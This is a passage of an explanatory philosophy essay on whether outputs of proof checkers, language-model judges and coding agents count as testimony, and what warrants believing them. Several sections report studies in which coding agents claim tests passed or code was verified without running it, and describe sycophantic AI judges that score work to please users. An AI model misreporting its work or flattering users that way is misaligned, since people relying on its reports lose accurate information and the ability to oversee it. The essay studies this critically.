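# Machine Verification Reports and the Epistemology of Testimony

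## What is a machine verification report, and what is the question about trusting it?

A machine verification report is a computer program's output indicating whether a piece of work has passed a check. The work may be a mathematical proof, a piece of software, or an answer written by an AI system. Mathematicians, software developers and companies act on these reports every day, often when no one has read the work.

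Whether they are right to do so is a question for epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and proper belief. Epistemologists have long argued about testimony, which is telling others that something is so. Some hold that a hearer needs independent reasons to believe what a speaker says, while others hold that the hearer may believe it by default. A program's output raises the same issue, but a program may not be a speaker in the relevant sense. It may be more like a thermometer, whose reading people believe because they know it varies with the temperature.

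The answer may also depend on the kind of report. Take three invented ones:

- Sample A: a proof checker ends its run with "accepts, exit code 0".
- Sample B: a language model, which a user has asked to review a proof, writes "No errors found, 9/10".
- Sample C: a coding agent finishes a job and writes "I ran the test suite and all 412 tests pass".

### A proof checker

Sample A comes from a program that applies fixed logical rules to a fully written-out proof and then accepts or rejects it. The exit code is a number that a program returns to the operating system when it stops. By convention, 0 means success, and Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, documents it that way for its own checking tool. On the Lean Kernel Arena, a site that runs many proof checkers on a shared set of tests, 1 means that the checker found the proof invalid, and 2 means that it declined to process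 the input. A checker can therefore fail to reject a proof without accepting it, as the site's dummy checker *always-decline* does by returning 2 for every input.

The checkers on that site are all for Lean, a proof assistant, which is software for writing mathematics in a language exact enough for a computer to check. The user, human or AI, writes a formal statement (the theorem in Lean's language) and a formal proof of it. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, gives a small example in the slides *Lean*. A number n is odd if there is a whole number k such that n = 2k + 1. The formal statement is "odd 3", and a proof has to give a k and show that 3 = 2k + 1. Lean accepts a proof that uses k = 1, which makes the equation 3 = 3, and rejects one that uses k = 2, which makes it 3 = 5.

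Serious proofs are far too long for anyone to write out at this level of detail, so software generates much of the text. According to the *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter of The Lean Language Reference, Lean's elaborator translates the user's compact text into a much simpler core language. It may also run tactics, small programs that fill in missing steps. The result then goes to the kernel, the small part of the system that checks finished proofs but does not search for them. The kernel works through the proof piece by piece, computes what each piece establishes under the rules of the logic, and compares the outcome with the formal statement. Given the same proof and enough time and memory, it always gives the same result.

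The labour is divided this way so that if a bug in the elaborator or in a tactic produces a faulty proof, the kernel ought to reject it. *What is the kernel?*, an online guide to Lean's kernel, connects this design with the de Bruijn criterion. A proof assistant meets the criterion if it produces complete proofs in a small core language, so that people who want to believe a proof can ignore how the software found it and rely on the kernel alone. Lean's kernel is small enough for outsiders to rewrite from scratch. In November 2026 the Arena listed 36 checkers, some of them variants of others, in languages that include Rust, Haskell and COBOL.

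However, acceptance shows only that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in use. Lean cannot determine whether that statement is the theorem people have in mind, as The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explicitly says. The mathematics blog Xena gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Suppose someone writes, as a plausible-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel should reject any attempted proof of it, which would expose the mistake. This check would not expose a mistake that made the statement true but trivial. As the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns, anyone can give the name "TheRiemannHypothesis" to a complicated formula that does not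 state the Riemann hypothesis, and then prove that formula.

### A language model as judge

Sample B has no such rules behind it. A language-model judge is a language model instructed to grade or review work. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes the set-up as simply a powerful model plus judging instructions in a prompt. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is a few lines long. It addresses the model as an expert evaluator and instructs it to reason step by step before rating a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Other templates instruct the judge to choose between two responses or to compare one with a reference answer.

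The model then produces its verdict as it produces any other text. It computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, given all the text so far. The software picks one, and the process repeats until the text ends in "9/10". Training has shaped the model so that low scores tend to follow bad work. But nobody wrote down a rule for when a proof earns a 9, and nobody can point to a step where the model applied one. The reasoning the model prints before its score may identify real flaws, but the score doesn't follow from that reasoning the way a theorem follows from axioms.

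Unlike a language model's verdict, a kernel's verdict on a given proof cannot depend on how someone phrased the request. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested language models as judges of whether research and coding work met fine-grained criteria. Even advanced models' verdicts contained substantial noise, and weaker models were highly sensitive to changes in the prompt. Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts helped consistently, but each extra vote helped less.

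### An agent's account of a check

Sample C is a sentence about another program's output. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands. A test suite is a collection of short programs, each of which runs part of the code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. If the agent runs the suite, a test program prints the number of passes and failures, and that printout is as mechanical as sample A. But the language model generated sample C by the same word-by-word process that produces sample B, with the printout, if there was one, somewhere in the text before it.

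An agent's work therefore leaves two records, a log of the commands it ran and its written account of the work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared the two in real sessions with developers. They count a claim in a report as unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or if it goes beyond what those records establish. In one case, a user reported that tables were missing from a database. The agent changed the code and said the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to carry out.

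Of 435 separately sampled reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. That figure includes every kind of unfaithful claim, such as faulty technical explanations, so it is not the rate at which agents invent test results. It does show that an agent's statements can quite often fail to match the facts in its log.

### What makes a belief proper

Suppose someone reads one of these samples and believes it. Philosophers call whatever makes a belief epistemically proper its warrant. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* explains, Tyler Burge holds that a warranted belief must be reached by a good route to truth, though it may still be false. He recognises two kinds of warrant, justification and entitlement.

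Justification is warrant that consists in having reasons for the belief. Someone who has checked a thermometer against two others and found that they agree has reasons to believe its reading, and could give them to a doubter. A detective who infers a suspect's guilt from fingerprints and a motive also has reasons that could be given to a doubter.

Entitlement is warrant that does not depend on having reasons. A small child who sees a bright screen and believes there is one ahead could not explain why she should rely on her eyesight, yet her belief seems warranted. Fred Dretske, who also defends the notion, compares entitlements to legal rights. An American citizen acquires the right to vote at eighteen without doing anything to earn it, and has it even if she doesn't know it.

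Burge extends entitlement to what other people tell us, and an everyday case supports this. A traveller in a foreign city asks a stranger for directions, and the stranger says the hotel is three blocks down the road. The traveller knows almost nothing about the stranger or how honestly people in that city answer such questions. Still, it seems proper to believe the directions and start walking.

A defeater is information that removes the warrant a belief would otherwise have. For example, the thermometer's owner might learn that it has hung in direct sun all morning, or the stranger might add that he arrived in the city an hour ago. A defeater can itself be defeated, as when the owner finds that an awning shaded the thermometer. Warrant depends on whether any defeater remains undefeated.

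### Reasons first, or belief by default

Reductionism is the view that believing testimony requires positive reasons to think it reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. The believer must also have no undefeated defeater. The name comes from the idea that warrant from testimony reduces to warrant from other sources, such as perception, memory and inference. This idea goes back at least to David Hume.

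Anti-reductionism does not require positive reasons for believing testimony. A hearer may believe what a speaker says as long as there is no undefeated defeater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, which calls the view "non-reductionism", traces it to Thomas Reid. An older entry in the same encyclopedia describes it as the claim that testimony is a source of warrant in itself.

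In Burge's vocabulary, the reductionist holds that warrant for believing another's word is always justification, while the anti-reductionist allows it to be entitlement. The traveller's case favours anti-reductionism, because the traveller seems to have too few reasons for a justification. Reductionists reply with cases of gullibility. If no positive reasons are necessary, a reader with no particular ground for doubt may believe whatever an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website asserts, which looks irresponsible.

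In ordinary life, a hearer can often avoid the dispute by checking for themselves, as the traveller can do with the hotel in five minutes. With many machine reports, the hearer can't do this. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* page lists Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, at 112.1 million lines in the form that checkers read. The official checker takes about 34 minutes of computing time to check it, and the fastest takes about one minute. A person reading one line per second without stopping would need three and a half years, and would be unlikely to check it reliably.

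One could repeat the check on another machine, but not everyone has one powerful enough. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about 13 million lines long, the author's computer ran out of memory. The code compiled only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A successful rerun produces another report like sample A. That report is useful because whoever obtained it no longer has to take anyone's word that the checker accepted the proof, but belief in the theorem still rests on a program's output.

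If reductionism is right and applies to programs, a reader who believes sample A without independent reasons to think the checker is reliable lacks warrant, however good the checker actually is. If anti-reductionism is right and applies to programs, the same reader may be believing properly unless there is a defeater.

### Issued, run and sound

The reader may believe that the program issued the report, that the check ran, or that the work is sound. These beliefs are distinct, since each can be true while the next is false.

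A person can usually confirm that a checker issued a report by looking at the screen. But people often learn of a report second hand, from a press release or a colleague's message. Their belief that the checker printed "accepts" then rests on another person's word, and the ordinary debate about testimony applies to it directly.

In sample A, the check almost certainly ran, because the checker prints the line at the end of its run. But it may have run on the wrong thing, which is why the Lean community tells authors to make sure that Lean compiles the file containing the main theorem. In sample B, it is less clear that a check ran. The model produced an answer, but readers can't tell from the words "No errors found" whether its processing tracked each step of the proof or only the proof's general appearance.

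In sample C the check and the report are separate events, and either can occur without the other. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of agents that build other agents, compared the agents' final reports with their recorded actions. In the part of the study where agents built something new, the records contradicted six reports. In four of the six, the agent claimed that code worked or that it had verified the code, although the code, or the part in question, had never run in its final form. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) also compares final messages with command logs, and counts runs in which an agent claims that tests passed without having run any. The same study gives some reason to view agents more favorably. It planted tempting shortcuts in small coding tasks, and most of the 14 configurations it tried had no runs in which the agent took a shortcut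 and reported the job as done.

Even an honest report of a real test run doesn't establish that the work is sound. *FeatureArc* (2026) had coding agents add features to software in stages and scored each stage with tests that the agents could not see. When an agent's own last test run had passed, the work also passed the hidden tests in 52.7% of cases. The rate over all stages was 50.4%, so knowing that the agent's run had passed raised the expected pass rate by about two percentage points. The agents had chosen those checks themselves. A suite that a project's developers wrote beforehand might be a much better guide, but we can't tell from the sentence in sample C who wrote the 412 tests.

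## Are a checker's outputs testimony or instrument readings?

Reductionists and anti-reductionists disagree about what a hearer needs before believing testimony. Their dispute applies to a checker's output only if that output is testimony or is like testimony in the relevant respects. Most epistemologists hold that a friend who says the fuel tank is half full is testifying and that the fuel gauge isn't, but they disagree about why. A program that prints words about a proof has features of both the friend and the gauge.

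### What testimony demands of its source

In the broadest sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, testimony is a speaker's saying, telling or asserting something. An assertion puts a claim forward as true and ordinarily expresses the speaker's belief in it. Some definitions demand more. C. A. J. Coady's book *Testimony* (1992) gives three conditions, which Peter Graham discusses in *Testimony as Speech Act, Testimony as Source*. A speaker who states something testifies to it if and only if:

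1. the statement is evidence for what it says, and the speaker offers it as evidence;
2. the speaker has the competence, authority or credentials to state it truly;
3. the statement bears on a disputed or unresolved question, and the speaker directs it at people who need evidence on the matter.

Graham objected to Coady's definition in 1997 on the grounds that liars and incompetent witnesses testify too, even when their statements are not evidence of anything. Graham's own definition requires the speaker to offer the statement as evidence, intend the audience to believe that the speaker is competent, and believe that the statement bears on an open question. This standard is looser than Coady's for human witnesses but stricter for machines. A good proof checker has something like the competence Coady requires, but it has no intentions about what its users think of it.

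Graham now holds that this definition captures only one sense of "testify", that of performing a "confirmative" speech act. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish classify "testify" as a confirmative, along with "verify", "certify" and "validate". In a confirmative, the speaker expresses a belief reached by some truth-seeking procedure and intends the hearer to believe the claim because the speaker has that support. A referee who writes "I have checked this proof and it is correct" performs one. A referee could also write Sample B, "No errors found, 9/10", but whether Sample B is the same act depends on whether whatever produced it had such a belief and intention.

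Graham, following Paul Grice, says that the speaker intends the hearer to believe something, intends the hearer to recognise this intention, and intends that recognition to give the hearer a reason for the belief. A proof checker has none of these intentions. It prints "accepts" because its programmers wrote an instruction to print that word when a check succeeds. They wanted users to learn the results of checks, but they did not intend anyone to believe this particular theorem, which they may never have heard of. Language models are a harder case. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, presumes that current AI systems have no genuine mental states, but notes that some philosophers are more optimistic.

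Other definitions give more weight to what a hearer can learn. Jennifer Lackey argues in *The nature of testimony* (2006) that the concept has two aspects, and that rival accounts either conflate them or miss one. Lackey's later definition, which Freiman (2024) quotes in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, requires only one of the two. A speaker testifies by an act of communication if, partly because of its content, the speaker reasonably intends it to convey some information or someone reasonably takes it to convey that information. Sylvia Plath's diaries, published after her death, can therefore be testimony to readers she never meant to address. The speaker also need not believe the statement. Lackey's example is a creationist who teaches the theory of evolution without believing it.

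A user may well be reasonable in taking sample C, "I ran the test suite and all 412 tests pass", to convey that the tests passed. Lackey still excludes such outputs because she holds that testimony must come from persons, meaning beings with intentions, desires and motives, which for her include some animals. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) report a challenge from Billy Wheeler, who asks why a testifier must be the kind of thing that has beliefs and intentions if it needs neither to believe the statement nor to intend the hearer to receive it. One possible answer is that the diary and the lesson are things a person did with words, whereas a printout is not. But that restates the restriction without explaining why it should affect what a reader can learn.

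Elizabeth Fricker equates testimony with assertion, the act of telling, and excludes thermometers, fuel gauges and tree rings. Automated announcements at railway stations sound like a person making statements, and Fricker calls them "fake testimony". But she says that a traveller who discovers that a machine announced an airport's departure times keeps the same basis for believing them, because the announcement still relays what is known. This explanation works for an airport, where staff know the times before they are announced, but it doesn't carry over to sample A, "accepts, exit code 0". Perhaps nobody knew that the proof was valid before the checker ran, in which case the output had no knowledge to relay. If a reader gains knowledge from the word "accepts", that knowledge has to come from the checking itself.

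### Reading a gauge

Ernest Sosa's "Knowledge: Instrumental and Testimonial" (2006) treats knowledge from testimony as a kind of knowledge from instruments. People have no direct access to one another's minds, so they learn what others think through language, which Sosa counts as an instrument. In both cases, knowledge depends on output that would not easily be wrong. As Freiman and Miller present the view, someone with little idea of how a GPS device works can gain knowledge from using it because it is in fact reliable.

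Iizuka (2024) argues in *Taking It Not at Face Value* that Sosa also requires the user to have some non-arbitrary basis for assuming that the instrument is reliable, such as its past results or other people's word. Freiman (2023) explains in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* that Sosa makes an exception for the senses, a gift of evolution that people can believe without such a basis. Requiring this basis for instruments brings Sosa's view close to reductionism, although a strict reductionist could not accept a basis that itself consists of testimony.

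Freiman and Miller think Sosa is wrong about both people and instruments. They argue that people say many false things, so if testimony had to be generally reliable to give us knowledge, it would never do so. Sosa could reply that only the particular speaker needs to be reliable on the particular subject, just as we can believe a good thermometer even if thermometers in general are inaccurate.

Their point about instruments is more useful here. No clock is perfectly accurate, so scientists produce standard time by taking a weighted average of several atomic clocks and recalibrating any that drift too far. An instrument is reliable because people build it well, compare it with others and correct it. The Lean Kernel Arena allows a similar comparison of proof checkers, though averaging their results would make no sense. A clock can be slightly wrong and still useful, as Iizuka points out, since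 people only want the approximate time from it. But if one checker accepts a proof and another finds it invalid under the same rules, at least one is mistaken, and someone has to find out which.

Sanford Goldberg distinguishes relying on instruments from relying on people. Goldberg defines an instrument-based belief as one formed by relying on an instrument's output or "read-out". If a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or the way we used the program, because we can't assess the computer itself as rational or responsible. Goldberg concludes that a belief based on a thermometer is only as justified as the believer's own grounds for relying on it, such as its track record or the manufacturer's reputation. When someone believes a person, the speaker's care or carelessness also affects whether the belief is justified.

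If Goldberg is right and sample A is an instrument reading, its reader needs their own grounds for believing it, even if anti-reductionism is correct about human testimony. In 2017 Goldberg softened the contrast between instruments and testimony, allowing that the standards instrument makers follow can give users legitimate expectations, which bear indirectly on the justification of their beliefs. Goldberg still holds that the processes inside an instrument are merely causal, and that only a mind's processes can confer justification on someone else's belief. Freiman and Miller reply that this begs the question, since the dispute is about whether something without a mind can testify.

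### Positions in between

Freiman and Miller's own proposal is a middle category, quasi-testimony. An output belongs to it under these conditions:

- it is linguistic;
- the designers built the machine to produce it in a way that, to the recipient, sufficiently resembles human testimony;
- it conforms to a norm that derives from, or resembles, the norm for a person's testimony in the same setting.

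An automated gate announcement qualifies, and so does the date printed on a photograph, which works like a person's statement about when someone took the picture. A heart monitor's trace does not qualify because it isn't linguistic, and neither does a measurement that needs interpretation.

The prefix "quasi" marks four differences between machines and people. Machines do not speak playfully or imaginatively. They follow scripts and cannot easily adapt to contexts outside their programming. They also make different mistakes from people. A payment system once charged a driver 81 billion dollars for a tank of petrol, which no human cashier would have let pass. Finally, machines lack the moral worth of a human testifier.

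Freiman and Miller tied these differences to the technology of 2020, and wrote that playful, unscripted machines would require a rethink. Language models have since removed the first two. They write jokes on request and can move from tax law to poetry in one conversation. All four differences still apply to a proof checker. In particular, it cannot tell when a result is implausible, whereas a mathematician would see at once that something was wrong with a trivial formula named "TheRiemannHypothesis".

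Freiman's later term, "AI-testimony", applies to conversational systems and has three conditions. The output must state a proposition or allow the recipient to infer one. An AI must generate the output and software must deliver it, with no human other than the recipient directly involved. Receiving it must feel similar to receiving testimony from a person. The second condition excludes messages that someone composed in advance, such as a defibrillator's spoken instruction to attach the pads.

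Sample A seems to be excluded too, since a programmer chose the word "accepts" before the proof existed. But the boundary is unclear. Freiman counts a COVID-19 assistant's answers as testimony when it looks up and reports the number of vaccine doses given so far. A checker's error message may similarly include the name of the faulty theorem. It would be odd if a checker's rejections were testimony but its acceptances were not.

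Bell criticises the same condition with a different case. A student generates several essays with language models and hands one in. The professor realises that a machine wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media from it. Because the student selected the essay, it may not count as AI-testimony, though it seems an interesting example of the phenomenon. But a definition that separates selected outputs from the rest has some merit, because selection can matter a great deal. If a user requests ten reviews of a proof and shows a colleague only the one with a score of 9/10, the colleague has much less reason to believe that review than if it had been the only one requested.

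Christopher Green, who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, holds that machine testimony is testimony. Suppose two people believe that a train leaves at noon, one because a clerk said so and the other because an automated voice did. Green compares the beliefs' content, their epistemic status, the cognitive ability each believer exercised, and what the experience was like. If the beliefs match in all four respects, either both are testimonial or neither is, so he sees no need for a separate category for the machine's words.

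This is a reasonable rule for sorting beliefs. It can't establish that the reader of a machine's report has the same warrant as someone who listens to a person, because sameness of epistemic status is one of its premises. Whether the beliefs match in the other respects depends on the reader. Someone who mistakes sample B for a colleague's message believes it as they would believe a person, but someone who knows that a language model wrote it, and has seen the model give most proofs a 9, probably does not.

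Graham offers some support for Green's approach with the example of a pilot who sees burning driftwood that spells "S.O.S." and believes that someone on the island needs help. If lightning had set the wood alight in that pattern, there would be no speaker and so no testimony. Graham argues that the pilot's belief would still be justified in the same way as if a person had lit the fire, because the justification comes from the pilot's capacity to understand messages, which is reliable in normal conditions. So the absence of a speaker does not by itself deprive a reader of justification. But the pilot believes that a person left the message. A reader who knows that a program printed "accepts" doesn't think the program intended to communicate anything, so Graham's argument doesn't directly apply.

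### How the reader takes the output

Iizuka bases the whole classification on the reader's attitude. A reader who takes an output at face value regards its source as a testifier, while one who forms a belief by interpreting the output as a clue regards the source as an instrument. People can also be instruments in this sense. Graham describes a case of Goldberg's in which a patient, Phillip, is cheerful only on sunny days, and Susan, who treats him, knows this. When Phillip arrives looking cheerful and remarks that the sun is out, Susan believes it because of his mood, not because he said so.

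Iizuka argues that an inaccurate instrument can still be a good source of knowledge if it is stable, meaning that its output stays in a constant relation to the facts. Someone can learn the time from a clock that is always ten minutes fast if they know to subtract ten minutes. The user must also have good reason to believe that the instrument is stable, and a reliable way of turning its output into a belief. Repeatability is not enough for stability. The dummy checker *always-decline* gives the same result every time, but that result does not depend on the proof.

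For outputs taken at face value, the source's reliability matters, and so does the recipient's ability to filter out falsehoods. Iizuka gives a simple model. Let *a* be the probability that the source's statement is true, and *b* the probability that the recipient judges correctly whether to believe it, which the model assumes is the same for true and false statements. The recipient believes a true statement with probability *ab* and a false one with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a statement is true, given that the recipient believes it, is:

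*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

If the source is right 60% of the time and the recipient judges correctly 90% of the time, the share of accepted reports that are true is 0.54 / 0.58, or about 93%. A good filter can thus make up for a mediocre source. But if the recipient judges correctly only half the time (*b* = 0.5), the share is 60%, the same as with no filter. Readers of verification reports are often close to this second case, because they turn to a checker when they can't judge the work themselves.

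### Modelling AI systems as testifiers

Bell doubts that new categories are of much use, because a definition of AI-testimony does not help anyone decide which of two AI systems to believe. Bell suggests that philosophers instead model AI systems as testifiers. Unless an obvious difference between a system and a human affects the question at hand, they would reason about the system as if it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one.

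The method adapts Mary Hesse's theory of analogy in science. It requires the human and the AI system to have similar observable properties. In the human, those properties must produce the feature that interests us, such as being worth deferring to. There must also be no known difference that would prevent those properties from producing that feature in the AI system.

Suppose two language-model judges disagree about a proof. If they were human experts, a layperson could consider their track records, whether other experts agree with them, and whether they show signs of bias. The layperson can use the judges' track records in the same way. Agreement from other models is less informative if they learned from much the same text, but we can keep the analogy by imagining experts who all studied under one teacher. Bell allows such adjustments. For example, we might think about a medical system with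 a flat manner by imagining a nurse who lacks the usual emotional responses.

Bell concedes that the method is less suitable for questions about how an AI system works internally, such as what training it needs before its outputs can justify a belief. This seriously limits its use for verification reports, because a reader of sample B would like to know whether the model really followed the proof. The method is of little use for sample A, because readers can inspect a proof checker's rules, which are a better guide to its output than an imaginary referee would be.

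### The three samples compared

The table applies each account to the three samples. Its entries follow from the definitions and are not the philosophers' own verdicts. The entries for Coady, Graham and Lackey assume that language models have no intentions and are not persons.

| Account | A: "accepts, exit code 0" | B: "No errors found, 9/10" | C: "I ran the test suite and all 412 tests pass" |
|---|---|---|---|
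| Coady; Graham's 1997 definition | Not testimony: the source does not offer evidence | Not testimony, for the same reason | Not testimony, for the same reason |
| Lackey | Not testimony: no person | Not testimony, though it may convey information | Not testimony, though it may convey information |
| Elizabeth Fricker | Closer to a gauge than to an announcement | "Fake testimony" | "Fake testimony" |
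| Sosa | Instrumental | Instrumental, as all testimony is | Instrumental, as all testimony is |
| Goldberg | Instrument reading | Instrument reading | Instrument reading |
| Freiman and Miller | Probably quasi-testimony, like the date on a photograph | Quasi-testimony | Quasi-testimony |
| Freiman | Probably not AI-testimony: a pre-made message | AI-testimony | AI-testimony |
| Green | Testimony only if the reader believes it as they would a person | Testimony for a reader who does so | Testimony for a reader who does so |
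| Iizuka | Instrument, if the reader has to interpret the code | Testifier if taken at face value; instrument if the reader adjusts the score | Testifier if taken at face value; instrument if it is only a cue to check the log |
| Bell | Little to gain from the model | Model as a referee | Model as a colleague |

Much of the disagreement is over whether to classify an output by its source, its recipient or its wording. Coady, Graham, Lackey, Fricker and Goldberg look mainly at the source, so they treat a language model much like a proof checker as long as neither has a mind. Green and Iizuka look at the recipient. On their view, two people can read the same line and only one of them receives testimony. Freiman and Miller give weight to the wording, so a programmer could make sample A a clearer case of quasi-testimony by having the checker print "I have checked your proof and it is valid",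 without changing how it checks proofs.

The process behind an output is a better guide than its wording to what the reader needs to know, because the wording can change while the checking stays the same. Judged by process, sample A is an instrument reading. It is worth believing because what the checker prints has a known relation to whether the proof obeys the rules. Sample B reads like testimony, but unless the model has beliefs to express, its value depends on how closely its scores follow the quality of proofs. In that case, it should also be assessed as an instrument reading, though people understand the model much less well than a proof checker.

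Sample C is a statement about an instrument reading, the test program's printout. Freiman and Miller describe a constable who asks how his wife is and gets the answer "She's fine" through a neighbour, a woman hanging out laundry and a paperboy. Each of the three vouches only for having passed the message on accurately. An agent that copies the number 412 from a printout does a similar job. But unlike an honest paperboy, who speaks only when he has a message to pass on, a language model can produce the statement without any printout.

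### Does the label matter?

Calling a checker's reports "testimony" affects whether readers need grounds of their own for believing them, unless a default entitlement like the one Burge defends extends to programs. It also affects which doubts are relevant and what readers can do about them. One might object that the label makes no difference, because readers need to know how often reports of a given kind are right and the label doesn't change that. Fricker's traveller, who loses nothing on learning that the voice at the airport is artificial, seems to support this objection, but it leaves out the label's effects on readers' grounds and doubts.

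Learning that a witness has a motive to lie is a defeater for their testimony. A proof checker has no motives, so this kind of defeater doesn't apply to it, although the motives of anyone who tampered with the program would be relevant. The defeaters for sample A are those for an instrument, such as a bug, a hardware fault or the wrong input file. For sample B, the user's own request can be a defeater. If an author tells a referee that they hope the proof is right, that is hardly a reason to disregard a human referee's verdict, but it may be a reason to disregard a language model's, since these models are prone to sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear). In Iizuka's terms, a sycophantic judge is less stable because its score varies with the user's hopes as well as with the proof.

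How a sentence was produced can also matter more than its content. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, calls an output answerable to the facts to the extent that a mismatch between the two can affect whether a system produces, accepts or withdraws the output. "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" is strongly answerable if it comes from a calibrated laboratory test with logs and standards. The same sentence is only weakly answerable if a text-only system produces it because such numbers are typical of that kind of text.

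Sample C could arise in either way. If the agent ran the suite and the printout came before the sentence in the text, a failed test could have changed what the agent wrote. Without a run, a fault that the tests would have caught could not have changed the sentence in that way. A complete log that shows no test run is therefore a strong defeater for sample C. A human colleague's word might still be credible if the log were missing, since people usually remember whether they have run something.

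*The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella 2025) uses Edward Craig's distinction, later developed by Miranda Fricker, between informants and mere sources of information. We challenge informants, ask whether they are sincere, and treat their retractions as meaningful. With a mere source such as a thermometer, we check whether it is calibrated but don't ask whether it is honest. Petruzella observes that people ordinarily treat chatbots as informants, arguing with them and accepting their corrections. The paper describes how people behave here and does not offer this as a theory of what AI outputs are.

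There is no point in asking a proof checker to defend its verdict, but we can still fully explain why a proof passed, because every step either follows the rules or doesn't, and another program can recheck the steps. The model behind sample B will reply fluently if a user asks why it gave a 9. The reply is useful if it names something the user can check, such as a step that divides by zero, but it may not describe how the model reached the score. If the user objects and the model then says it was wrong, the objection may have been a good one, or the model may just have deferred to the user. For sample C, the best answer to "How do you know?" is the printout, preferably from the log and not from the agent.

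A speaker is insincere when they say one thing and believe another. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a machine with a direct route from its inner state to its printout can't do this. If it prints the wrong thing, it has broken down. This describes a proof checker well. Philip Nickel replies that a machine's speech can be insincere if its designer deliberately makes it depart from the truth. Freiman and Miller give the example of a phone system that tells callers they are third in line because its designers think it will keep them waiting patiently. In Nickel's sense, a checker rigged to print "accepts" for every proof would be insincere, but an investigator would look for the deception in the code and its author.

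Wheeler distinguishes testifiers by their ability to deceive or withhold information. In *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, Weng Hong (2026) also uses an argument about deception, and concludes that AI testimony does not need the prefix "quasi". Freiman and Miller think the ability to deceive is too much to require. A gate announcement does the same job whether an employee or a computer makes it, even though only the employee could be lying.

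Sincerity is hardest to set aside with sample C, because agents sometimes claim to have verified code that they never ran. A user might call this lying. Bell lists sincerity among the human properties with no counterpart in AI systems, which would make such a claim a malfunction. Users can compare a report with a log, as Yang and colleagues did, without deciding which description is right. But the two descriptions suggest different patterns of error. Lies tend to occur where they are useful and hard to detect, while a faulty gauge's errors don't depend on who benefits. If an agent's false reports are concentrated in failed tasks and unlogged steps, users should check those places first, whether or not the agent has any beliefs to misrepresent.

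## If a machine cannot answer for its word, who stands behind the report?

If a colleague says the tests passed and they didn't, the listener has someone to complain to. A user who catches a coding agent in the same false statement can correct it or stop using it, but it is hard to see what it would mean to complain to the agent. Some philosophers think this difference affects whether the user had a good reason to believe the statement in the first place, because a speaker's willingness to answer for a claim is part of the reason to believe it.

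### Giving one's word

Richard Moran defends the assurance view of testimony in *Getting Told and Being Believed*. He argues that by telling us something, a speaker openly takes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives us a different kind of reason for belief than ordinary evidence does. Peter Graham illustrates the difference in a review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*. If you watch a friend walk to the fridge for another beer, you have evidence that there is beer in it. But your friend hasn't vouched for anything, so you have no complaint if the fridge is empty. If your friend tells you there is beer in the fridge, you have a right to complain if this is false or if they had no good reason to say it.

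Graham reconstructs how a right to complain gives the hearer a reason to believe a claim. The speaker would probably not have risked a complaint without good grounds for the claim, so there probably are good grounds. For Moran, someone who overhears the conversation has the same reason, although only the person addressed can complain. Similarly, all drivers can expect most cars to keep roughly to the speed limit, although only the police can enforce it.

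Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes telling as an invitation. A man looks as if he needs to know the time, and a woman tells him it is noon. He slights her if he sees no reason at all to believe her, unless his doubts are about something other than her, such as a watch he saw her bang against a lamp-post. Hinchman holds that the man becomes entitled to believe her simply by recognising what she is doing, without first gathering evidence that she is reliable. This is a form of anti-reductionism, but it requires a speaker to issue the invitation.

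The hearer can also refer challenges back to the speaker. Nickel, in *Assurance views of testimony*, calls this epistemic buck-passing. Suppose Frost tells you that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library, and someone asks you to prove it. You can say that Frost told you so, and Frost then has to justify the claim. A driver who runs out of petrol because the gauge was wrong has nobody to refer a challenge to, except perhaps whoever made or maintained the gauge.

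### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that AI outputs leave us in a position like the driver's. They build on the work of Robert Brandom, who holds that the meaning of a claim lies in what follows from it and what it rules out. Their argument has six steps:

1. Asserting something is an action. Someone who asserts that an object is pure copper is committed to its conducting electricity and to its not being aluminium, and takes on a duty to defend the claim with reasons.
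2. Only an agent that others can hold responsible can take on such a commitment.
3. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for its actions.
4. A machine therefore cannot assert anything, and its outputs are not testimony.
5. Without a person who vouches for it, a machine's output gives nobody a reason for belief.
6. The people who might vouch for an output often have little ability to verify it, so holding them responsible for it may be unjust.

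The last two steps describe the gap. Either nobody stands behind the output, or somebody has to stand behind a claim they could not check.

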